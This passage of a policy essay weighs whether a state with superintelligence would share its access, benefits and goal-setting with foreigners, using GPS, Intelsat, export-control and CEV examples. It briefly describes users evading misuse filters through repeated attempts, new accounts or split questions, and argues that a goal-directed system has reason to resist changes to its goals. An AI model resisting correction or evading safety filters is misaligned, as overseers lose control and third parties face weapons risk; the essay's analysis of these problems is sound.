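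If this deterrence works, several countries will keep comparable systems and go on competing for foreign users. But Hendrycks and colleagues say the stalemate may postpone superintelligence. The incentive to compete would then survive mainly because there was no superintelligence to share. Deterrence could also fail, since it requires rivals to notice a secret project in time and be willing to risk war over it.

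The precedents apply best if AI research speeds up only modestly and several countries build superintelligence within a short time of each other. A country that withheld its system would then leave customers to the others, as the United States would have done by closing GPS while the Soviet Union offered GLONASS. Nobody knows whether progress will be that slow, but anyone who relies on this first condition must assume it will.

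### What each extra user costs

A GPS satellite does the same work whether ten receivers or ten billion pick up its signal, but an AI system has to do new computing for every request. If a government ran its superintelligence on a million chips and each foreign health ministry needed a thousand of them, serving 100 ministries would take a tenth of the chips.

Even today's prices are high for many people. Dennis and colleagues calculated in January 2025 that moderate use of one leading model cost about $18 a month, roughly 9 percent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. A ChatGPT subscription at $20 a month cost at least a fifth of the average income in the poorest group of countries. The price of a given amount of AI output was already falling quickly, so the same work probably costs much less now.

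High costs don't stop a company from serving foreigners who can pay. If a request costs two cents to answer and the customer pays three, the company makes a profit. Companies also give away a lot of limited access, and Dennis and colleagues suggest that they may be pricing below cost to gain users while the market is still growing. Pricing below cost is only worth doing while other companies might win those users instead.

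The larger cost of sharing a superintelligence would be the value of the other work its chips could have done. Suppose an hour on a chip costs $2 to run and a foreign hospital will pay $5 for it. The owner makes $3 by selling the hour. But if the owner could use that hour to design better chips, and valued that work at $50, it would make $48 by keeping the hour, which is $45 more than it would make by selling to the hospital.

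A state racing a rival might value nearly all of its computing this way, and so keep it for itself. The pressure would ease once the race was over or chips became plentiful. A superintelligence might well help make them plentiful, but building the factories and power stations would still take time.

Foreigners can pay for some of the hardware. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement to let Qatar import up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028, worth tens of billions of dollars. This spreads the expense, but while chips are scarce, sending them to Qatar leaves fewer for the United States. American companies will run the data centres that get up to 200,000 of the chips, so Qatar's national AI company will control at most a third of the total.

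Cost matters much less if the builder gives foreigners the results of the system's work instead of time on the system. If a superintelligence designs a malaria vaccine, it does the computing once, and any number of countries can then copy the formula, just as any number of receivers can use the GPS signal. Countries would still need factories and clinics to make and deliver the vaccine, much as Indian farmers needed fertiliser and water for the new wheat. But the builder could share many of the most valuable things a superintelligence might produce, such as medicines, crop designs and scientific discoveries, at almost no cost.

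### One system for medicine and weapons

The United States could safely improve civil GPS partly because the military had its own encrypted signal. AI has no equivalent, since the same model can help develop both vaccines and biological weapons.

Companies try to block dangerous uses with filters, which are programs that check requests and answers. They can also sell a weaker model and keep the strongest for themselves. The leading American laboratories all have stronger models than the ones they offer the public, though not necessarily because of the danger. A company may still be testing a model, or may find it too expensive to run for millions of people.

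Anthropic's stated reason for restricting release is danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The reasoning is close to that of the 1996 GPS policy, and the deliberate error in GPS ended sooner than expected, so such a restriction can be temporary. But if a company that makes its money by selling access to its models thinks its filters aren't good enough, separating harmful uses from legitimate ones must already be difficult, and more capable systems will probably make it harder.

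Filters against the worst weapons also have to work better than GPS jamming does. If jamming stops 80 percent of an enemy's guided missiles from hitting their targets, it prevents roughly 80 percent of the damage. With a biological weapon, a single success could do most of the harm. Suppose each dangerous request has an independent 1 percent chance of getting past a filter. Someone who tries 100 times has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent chance of getting at least one request through. A company can close an account after a few blocked requests, but a determined group can open more accounts or split a dangerous question into parts that look harmless.

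Hendrycks and colleagues think that states should treat superintelligence as a problem of nonproliferation, as they did with nuclear materials. They want governments to keep track of advanced chips, protect the parameters of the most capable models from theft, and have AI companies screen users, much as firms that make DNA to order check each order against a list of known pathogens. Hospitals and businesses abroad could still be customers under such a system. But Hendrycks and colleagues reject the open release of advanced American models, because they think attackers have the advantage in biological and cyber warfare, and because nobody can withdraw a model once it has been published.

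Chinese open-weight models limit what American restraint can achieve. If a Chinese company publishes a model with similar capabilities eight months later, withholding the American model delays access by eight months. That delay may be useful if hospitals and software companies use it to prepare, but it does not permanently separate civil from military use. The US government eventually accepted the spread of strong encryption, but it might be much less willing to accept an adversary with help from a superintelligence.

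Filters also could not remove the military benefit that comes from economic growth. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a large number of capable AI agents would be like a skilled workforce, so a country's economic power would come to depend on how many chips it had to run them on. A rival that used an American superintelligence only for accounting, logistics and engineering would still grow richer, and could spend some of its new wealth on its army. Dennis and colleagues raise the possibility of sharing AI without the capabilities that matter most to national security, but add that this could be hard to do and that the remaining capabilities might not be very useful.

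In this respect, superintelligence looks more like encryption or nuclear technology than like GPS. Sharing it with allies is less of a problem, since a state has less reason to worry about what a government it trusts will do with the system. Sharing finished products is also less of a problem, because a vaccine, for example, gives its recipient far less military power than access to the system that designed it would.

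### How long the builder would need foreigners

AI developers need foreigners at least as much as Comsat did. Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, any American crash programme to build superintelligence would have to employ many Chinese nationals, because they make up a large share of the top researchers. In August 2026, the State Department started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026).

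Developers also need customers, unlike the builders of all the state-funded technologies. The Pentagon paid for GPS out of its budget and would have built it without any civilian users. Companies build today's leading AI systems, and they have to earn or borrow the money for the next one. More than a billion people already use AI, so closing it off to the world would require a government decision, as opening GPS did.

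The spread of AI through markets is probably the best evidence that foreigners would get access to more advanced AI, and little of that evidence comes from the history of state-built technologies. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate efforts to share AI may be redundant, because markets might spread it anyway. By early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. But markets leave some people out. About a third of the world's population still lacked reliable internet access at that time.

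But the billion users have access to systems that the US government has so far let companies sell. That can change quickly. In 2026 the government made Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to its two most capable models, then reversed the order. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI is most strategically important. If they are right, the government will be most likely to take decisions about sharing away from companies just as the systems approach superintelligence.

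A company's own reasons for selling access could also weaken. Suppose a Swiss drug maker pays an AI company $1 million to help design a medicine that will earn $500 million. The AI company accepts because it has no laboratories, no experience of clinical trials and no sales staff. If its next system could organise the laboratory work, trials and sales, the company might prefer to develop the medicine itself. Swiss patients could still buy the medicine, but the drug maker would lose access to the AI and have to compete with its former supplier.

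A builder would probably stop needing foreigners in stages. It might first be able to do without foreign researchers, since the system would be doing AI research itself. It would need foreign chip suppliers for longer, because factories would still have to be built even if the system could design them perfectly. The United States is trying to shorten that period. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making advanced chips at home, in case a war over Taiwan cuts off the supply. This is sensible, but each new American factory also reduces Washington's need to keep its foreign suppliers happy.

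Foreign suppliers and customers therefore have the most influence before a superintelligence exists. Forethought argues that if the United States built AGI alone, other countries would be largely excluded from controlling it and from sharing its benefits.

A state that fears sabotage of its project also has a reason to convince its rivals that they will be safe and reasonably prosperous if the project succeeds. Dennis and colleagues suggest that even a very dominant United States might offer its competitors restricted access for this purpose. None of the earlier cases involved quite this motive; nobody threatened to attack Intelsat, for example. The motive could be powerful, but it would last only until the system could protect its builder from serious damage.

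### Limiting and withdrawing access

A state can control access to AI far more precisely than access to GPS. A company that runs a model on its own computers can see each request, refuse users from a particular country, slow their service or close one person's account. If a state is more willing to open a technology that it can close again, this control should make it more willing to open AI.

The chips are harder to control once they are abroad, and the United States tightened its rules on them in November 2026. American law already required a licence to send advanced AI chips to a company with its headquarters in China. But a Chinese company could rent time on the same chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap:

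- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo.
- A data centre that starts serving such customers after it has received the chips needs a licence too.
- Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November to get one, which gives them until 17 February 2027.
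- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because the bureau sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. American companies operating in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports.

The rule is also meant to separate harmless uses from dangerous ones. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products in online shops or posts on social media. It has no similar exemption for general-purpose models, presumably because the same model could help a shop or an army.

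The rule may have large effects in China. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to foreign data centres. If the whole Chinese industry slowed this much, its models would become a weaker substitute for American ones, and the United States would have less reason to offer its own on generous terms.

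Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records that the bureau filed the rule on 16 November. The Commerce Department named its first 33 export packages the same day. Both policies fit the aim stated in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which is for the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes while making sure that nobody uses it to threaten American security. The agreement with Qatar followed a week later. It requires data centres to check who their customers are and puts the bureau in charge of monitoring them.

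This is much the same policy that the United States settled on for GPS, which was to serve nearly everyone but keep a way to deny the service to enemies. Supporters of the argument from precedent can fairly claim that the same thing is happening again.

American control over chips abroad has limits, however. A chip in a Malaysian data centre will keep running regardless of what an official in Washington decides. The main threat to an operator that ignores the rule is being denied more chips, and the bureau says it may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting their exports to the United States. These threats work because operators want the next generation of American chips. The threats would be less effective if China could supply good chips.

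The ability to withdraw access gives a state a reason to start sharing but not to continue, and it can even become a reason to share in bad faith. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state could let other countries come to depend on its AI for their public services, then threaten to cut them off unless they changed their policies. It could also restrict trade that would otherwise have gone ahead, then demand concessions for lifting the restrictions. Lyndon Johnson used a milder version of this kind of pressure when he released grain to India a month or two at a time.

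India could respond to its dependence on foreign wheat by growing more of its own, and Europe responded to its dependence on GPS by building Galileo. A country that depended on another's superintelligence might not be able to do the same, because by the time it had built its own system, the other country's would be far better.

### Why a promise to keep sharing might not hold

A nation might promise in advance to keep serving foreigners after it built a superintelligence. They could rely on this promise without trusting the nation's intentions if they could see that the nation would lose by breaking it.

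Suppose the leading state earns 10 a year from trade with the countries it serves. It could gain 30 at once by cutting them off and taking over their export markets, but then the trade would end. Over ten years, it would earn 100 by continuing to serve them and 30 by cutting them off, so even a selfish government would keep its promise to serve them.

Now suppose a superintelligence lets the state produce at home everything it used to import, and protects it from any retaliation. The trade is then worth nothing to the state. Keeping the promise brings in 0 and breaking it still brings in 30, so the same selfish government breaks it.

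Foreign governments can work this out before the system exists, so they would give the promise little weight even if the leaders who made it were sincere. Those leaders might not be in office when it came time to keep the promise, and their successors would face the new incentives.

The usual incentives for a state to keep its international promises all weaken if it stops depending on other states. A state protects its reputation so that others will trust it later, and it obeys treaties partly because others can retaliate. When the United States kept its promise to renegotiate Intelsat's terms, it still needed the other members. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would have no comparable need for other states.

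This is a serious problem for people who want the United States to secure a commanding lead. Their argument is roughly that superintelligence will bring overwhelming military power, so democracies must get it before China does. A lead of perhaps two years would also give them time to make the system safe. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it could offer China and others a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs if they accepted limits on their own AI.

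Under this plan, the United States would make its offer just when it had the least need to honour it. China might accept because it had no better choice, but it would have little reason to believe the promise. If Chinese leaders expected this, they would have a strong motive to stop the American project before it succeeded. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues make much the same objection to that proposal, arguing that China would not wait for American terms.

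The argument about broken promises shows that foreigners couldn't count on the leader to keep sharing, but not that the leader would stop. A decisive advantage might also let the leader give away a lot while losing little. If a superintelligence raised a country's yearly output from 100 to 10,000, the country could give away 1 percent, as much as it used to produce in total, and still have 9,900. And if no other country could threaten it, it would have little to fear from giving them medicines or better crops.

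A government that cared even slightly about foreigners might share the benefits of superintelligence with them. But governments don't always give what they can easily afford. The United Nations has long had a target for rich countries to spend 0.7 percent of national income on foreign aid, and only five of 31 exceeded it in 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues.

The incentives behind the earlier openings would then be little help in predicting what such a country would do. It would have no rival to outcompete, no supplier to keep happy and no attack to fear, so it would gain almost nothing by serving foreigners, though doing so would also take almost none of its resources. The outcome would depend on what the people in control of the system wanted and on the goals they had given it.

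## Access to a superintelligence and a say in its goals

Access was nearly all that foreign users of GPS needed. A satellite sends the same signal to an American tanker and an Iranian one, and doesn't help either reach port first. A sovereign superintelligence, by contrast, would act in the world on goals that someone chose. A foreigner who could use it freely would still need to know whether those goals took her interests into account.

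### Customers, beneficiaries and participants

Suppose a grandfather puts an office building into a trust for his grandchildren. A dentist who rents a room there is a customer. The trustees treat her well because she pays, and they may replace her if somebody else offers more. The grandchildren are beneficiaries, so the trustees must act in their interest even though the grandchildren pay nothing. The grandfather is a participant because he wrote the terms of the trust, including whom it serves.

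Foreigners could relate to a superintelligence as customers, beneficiaries or participants. Customers have access to its services. Beneficiaries' welfare counts in its goals, even if they never use it. Participants help choose those goals, so they share control of it.

A customer is the least secure, because the system's owner may stop needing her money. A beneficiary is safer, since the system has a reason to help her even if her country has nothing to sell. But other people decide what counts as her welfare, and they may get it wrong. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) mentions *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots protect people from harm but disregard their liberty. Everyone in the story is a beneficiary. If they had been participants, with a say in the robots' goals, they could have objected before anyone switched the robots on.

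### Two systems that offer the same medicine

An impartial superintelligence would give everyone's welfare equal weight, while a nation-first one might give a foreigner's welfare a tenth of the weight of a citizen's. Suppose each designs a malaria vaccine, and sharing the formula would bring foreigners 1,000 units of benefit but reduce the home country's welfare by 1 unit. Both systems would share it, because even the nation-first one would count the foreign benefit as 100 units, far more than the home country's loss.

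Suppose the world has only 100 doses of another drug. The home country and a foreign country each have 50 severely ill patients, who would gain 30 years of life from a dose, and 50 mildly ill patients, who would gain 10. The impartial system treats the severely ill in both countries and saves 3,000 years of life. The nation-first system counts a foreigner's 30 years as 3, which is less than a citizen's 10, so it gives all 100 doses to its own country and saves 2,000 years.

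The two systems could also give different advice in a trade negotiation, where the difference would be harder to notice. Say a foreign ministry is selling copper to the home country's companies and asks the system what price to accept. The ministry would sell for anything above $60 a unit, and the companies would pay up to $100. The impartial system might suggest $80, halfway between, and the nation-first system $65. At $65 the ministry still gains from the deal and may be grateful for the advice, but on a million units it unknowingly receives $15 million less than it would have at $80.

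This is why generous access is weak evidence about a system's goals. Suppose a foreign government thinks a system is equally likely to be impartial or nation-first. It expects an impartial system to share its medicines 95 percent of the time and a nation-first one 80 percent of the time, because sharing sacrifices little and wins goodwill. If the system then shares, the chance that it is impartial rises only from 50 to 54 percent. The scarce drug is a much better test, but foreigners see the result only after the doses are gone. A nation-first system could also act fairly in small conflicts so that foreigners trust it in a large one.

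A superintelligence that cared only slightly about foreigners could still make them all comfortable if the economy grew large enough. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a superintelligence using self-replicating spacecraft to open up the resources of space. According to *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a summary of their argument, 0.00001 percent of output might then be more than enough to give every human an income of $40,000. This would take an economy roughly 30 million times the size of today's, so it is a very distant prospect.

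A comfortable life might not be enough for foreigners, because many people also care about what happens in the world beyond their own lives, and those wishes compete for resources however rich everyone is. A country could have excellent hospitals, for example, and still lose every dispute over its borders. A reader's comment on Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later account of his proposal, grants that comfort would be enough for people who only want happy, normal lives.

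### Whether there would be a later chance

GPS and the internet's naming system opened slowly. Civilians got the full accuracy of the open GPS signal about 27 years after the Pentagon approved the programme, and the United States gave up its oversight of ICANN 18 years after ICANN's founding. In the meantime, other governments could complain, bargain or build their own systems. The delay did little lasting harm because they never lost those options.

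A superintelligence might leave other countries no chance to gain a say in its goals later. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that the first project to build one might quickly automate almost the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and claim the resources of space. Forethought calls this speculative. If it did happen within a year or two, though, foreigners would not have the 18 years that passed before the ICANN transfer. The system would use its power to pursue its initial goals, and nobody outside could force a change.

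The argument depends on fast progress in one place. If several countries built comparable systems over a decade, they would have to bargain with one another, and outsiders would have many later chances to be heard. GPS is also somewhat encouraging, because its planners included an open signal from the beginning. The builders of a superintelligence could likewise try to prepare for a later opening in three main ways.

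The builders could make the system's goals revisable, but this is difficult because a system that pursues a goal has a reason to protect it. A system meant to make one nation rich can predict that a new goal of helping everyone would leave that nation less rich, so its present goal gives it a reason to resist the change. Yudkowsky recalls seeing this problem early on and concluding that designers have to build in the ability to accept corrections. Even if they succeed, somebody has to have the authority to make the corrections. A revisable system helps Brazilians only if Brazil has a say or the builder's government changes its mind.

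A second possibility is to plan a handover from the start. The United States did this with the internet's naming system, but completed the handover 16 years late. A government with a decisive strategic advantage might never complete one, because it would have little reason to keep its promise.

Programmers could instead put the handover into the system's own goals, so that on a certain date it would begin to answer to a council of all nations. No later president could then cancel the handover just by changing his mind. Foreigners would have to verify that the instruction was there and would work, which could be very difficult. The system could also give one country lasting advantages before the date arrived. If it spent five years claiming mineral deposits for that country and then became impartial, the country might keep the deposits.

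The builders could also start with a system that only carries out limited orders, and leave the choice of long-term goals until more people had agreed on them. Arbital recommends something like this, with the first advanced system performing specific tasks, including one that removes the immediate danger from AI, and a system with open-ended goals coming later. This seems the most promising of the three options, because a mistake in a single order is easier to correct than a mistake in a permanent goal. But an obedient system controlled by one government would put that nation first whenever told to, so outsiders would also need some control over which orders it accepted.

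### The case for including everyone from the start

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper proposes giving the system a goal that already includes everyone. He starts with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Handing Fred box A follows his instructions without helping him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

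Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to the whole human race. The system would work in roughly three steps:

1. It would model people's minds in enough detail to predict how their wishes might change.
2. It would estimate what they would want if they knew more, had thought for longer, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed together.
3. It would act where those wishes broadly agreed and hold back where they didn't.

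In Arbital's example, the system would stop a rogue AI from turning people into paperclips because nearly everyone would want it to, but it would leave pizza toppings alone because people would go on disagreeing about them. A strong, settled wish held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent, so agreement doesn't mean a simple majority.

This is an odd kind of participation, because nobody votes and the system estimates what people would choose. But a farmer in Peru would count as much as any of the programmers. Yudkowsky calls the programmers "ordinary shmucks" with no special claim to decide the future, and one of his aims is to avoid "hijacking the destiny of humankind". He admits that the programmers would still choose the method, and that handing the decision to humanity "is still a decision".

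Yudkowsky also aims to give people no motive to fight over the design. If each group expects the winner to build its own values into the system, each has a reason to sabotage the others. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who sincerely fear making a mistake and ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew building the system. They would like to tell him to follow the Qur'an, but he would never agree. The best advice he might accept is to include the whole world, and since the programmers could be wrong too, they ought to follow it themselves. They can do so with hope, because they expect that people who knew more would accept Islam.

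Arbital makes a similar point with two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither wants an AI programmed with the other's figure, and both would reject a figure in between. They can still agree to have the AI determine the mass by sound scientific methods, especially if they don't know what it will conclude.

The argument is most persuasive to builders who worry that their own values might be mistaken. The terrorists in Yudkowsky's example are unusually humble, and he sets aside projects run by people who simply want to take over the world. A government that was sure it was right, or didn't care whether it was, could reject the argument's first step.

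In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed a simpler commitment called the common good principle. It holds that people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and to serve "widely shared ethical ideals", as quoted in *Superintelligence 28*, another of Katja Grace's reading guides to the book. Bostrom suggested that companies and states could adopt the principle voluntarily at first and make it law later. In one version, a country whose output exceeded 90 percent of the world's would share the excess equally among everyone. Although the principle is meant to benefit everyone, it doesn't by itself give anyone a vote.

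Bostrom wanted people to commit to sharing early, while nobody knew who would win. Suppose two countries are equally likely to build the first superintelligence, and the future is worth 100 to the winner. If they race, haste has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing, so each can expect 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40. If they cooperate, avoid the disaster and share equally, each gets 50, so both should agree. Once one country has a 90 percent chance of winning, it can expect 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72 from racing, which is more than the 50 it would get from sharing.

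A reader's comment on *Superintelligence 28* objects that everyone would support the principle beforehand, but whoever got ahead would be unlikely to share, particularly with enemies. The numbers support this objection, so an early commitment would also need a means of enforcement.

### The case against including everyone

A government answers to its own citizens and usually spends their taxes on them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a scenario in which the US government brings all AGI development into one project under its direct control. If Americans paid for such a project and risked a foreign attack on it, many would expect its system to put them first. They might accept that the system should give some weight to foreigners' welfare but find the idea of equal weight absurd.

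Bostrom doubts that paying for a superintelligence entitles the sponsor to own the outcome, because the project endangers everybody. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so a project that put all of humanity at risk would endanger about 24 foreigners for every American. The summary of his paper with Dafoe and Flynn states the underlying principle that people forced to take a risk should get a share of any reward. This is a good argument for sharing the benefits with foreigners, but it less clearly supports giving them a say in the project. A factory's owners may owe compensation to a town they endanger without owing it seats on the board, though the town could reasonably expect a say in whether the factory opens.

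CEV may also be unworkable. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that some of the problems might be impossible or ill-defined, and that he might scrap the idea the following year. In his later Arbital account, he still considered it much too complicated for a first system. Even a government that supported universal inclusion wouldn't have a design it could use.

Including everyone also means including people with bad aims. Yudkowsky worries that 80 percent of humanity might still be selfish after the system had allowed for greater knowledge and reflection. They could vote to exclude the other 20 percent, or to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. He suggests a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or shut the system down. On Arbital, he adds a check based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors, which could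 reject the result but not edit it. Both safeguards seem sensible, but they give the builders back some of the privilege that CEV was meant to remove.

A small hostile group could be dangerous too, depending on how the system settles disagreements. Under one method, if people can't agree, a lottery picks one person to decide everything. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, the other 99 percent would create a heaven, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the 99 percent. They would prefer a future worth 0, so the hostile 1 percent could demand all the world's resources in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky added this problem to the Arbital entry in 2023, crediting Thomas Cederborg, and concluded that bargaining must not start from such a lottery. A better rule might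 solve the problem, but it is worrying that such a serious flaw was so easy to miss.

Giving every person equal weight could even start the fights it is supposed to prevent. The same reader on Arbital points out that it would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved. Americans would have about 4 percent of the influence over a system that their government might otherwise control completely. The US government would therefore have a strong motive to refuse, and the project could hardly go ahead without it.

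### A project run by a coalition

In Forethought's treaty proposal, the philosopher William MacAskill accepts this and would share the choice among a few governments. He suggests nine founders: the United States and its four Five Eyes partners, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. The limits they set on the system's goals should keep it from being loyal to any one country or person.

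That rule would protect outsiders by forbidding the nation-first system. It wouldn't clearly forbid a system loyal to the nine founders as a group, although the project's stated aim is to benefit all humanity. Votes follow equity, and setting the system's goals takes two-thirds of them. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them, so if all nine agreed, they would have at least 67 percent and could set the goals without anyone else's votes.

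The founders have only about 9 percent of the world's people. Countries that followed the project's rules would share 10 percent of the equity, half of it divided equally among them and half by population. If 180 countries with 7 billion people qualified, Nigeria would get about 0.2 percent. A seat on the board requires more than 1 percent of the investment, so Nigeria would have to buy much more to get one. Without a seat, Nigerians would be customers with a small income from the project and its promise to respect their country's sovereignty and give them a fair share of newly valuable resources.

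MacAskill calls this membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to keep one country from deciding alone. China could join and buy equity, but he assumes the United States wouldn't accept China as a founder. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to make China more likely to join.

Forethought also argues that a coalition of democracies captures most of the benefit of including everyone. Replacing one ruler with a system that represents a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while expanding from several hundred million to 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. This is a good reason to prefer a coalition to a dictator, but the coalition would still exclude nine people in ten. Forethought adds that wider membership might make authoritarian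 rule more likely. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join. The question was about national government, so the survey is only indirect evidence of how people would want to run a superintelligence.

*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes instead leaving development to companies that foreigners could invest in, under rules set by the host government. This would need less change because it is close to today's arrangements. Foreign shareholders would profit if the companies did well, but the host government would decide what the companies could build, so owning shares would be a poor substitute for a vote on the system's goals.

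MacAskill has become less sure that an international project is a good idea. In a note to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he explains that he now thinks AI research may speed up less than he once expected, and that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems follow their intended goals. He also concedes that the United States might refuse to let other founders hold switches that could shut down its data centres. Each founder might instead own a fixed share of the chips and be able to destroy only those. If the United States owned half, it would still have a working system after its partners destroyed the other half.
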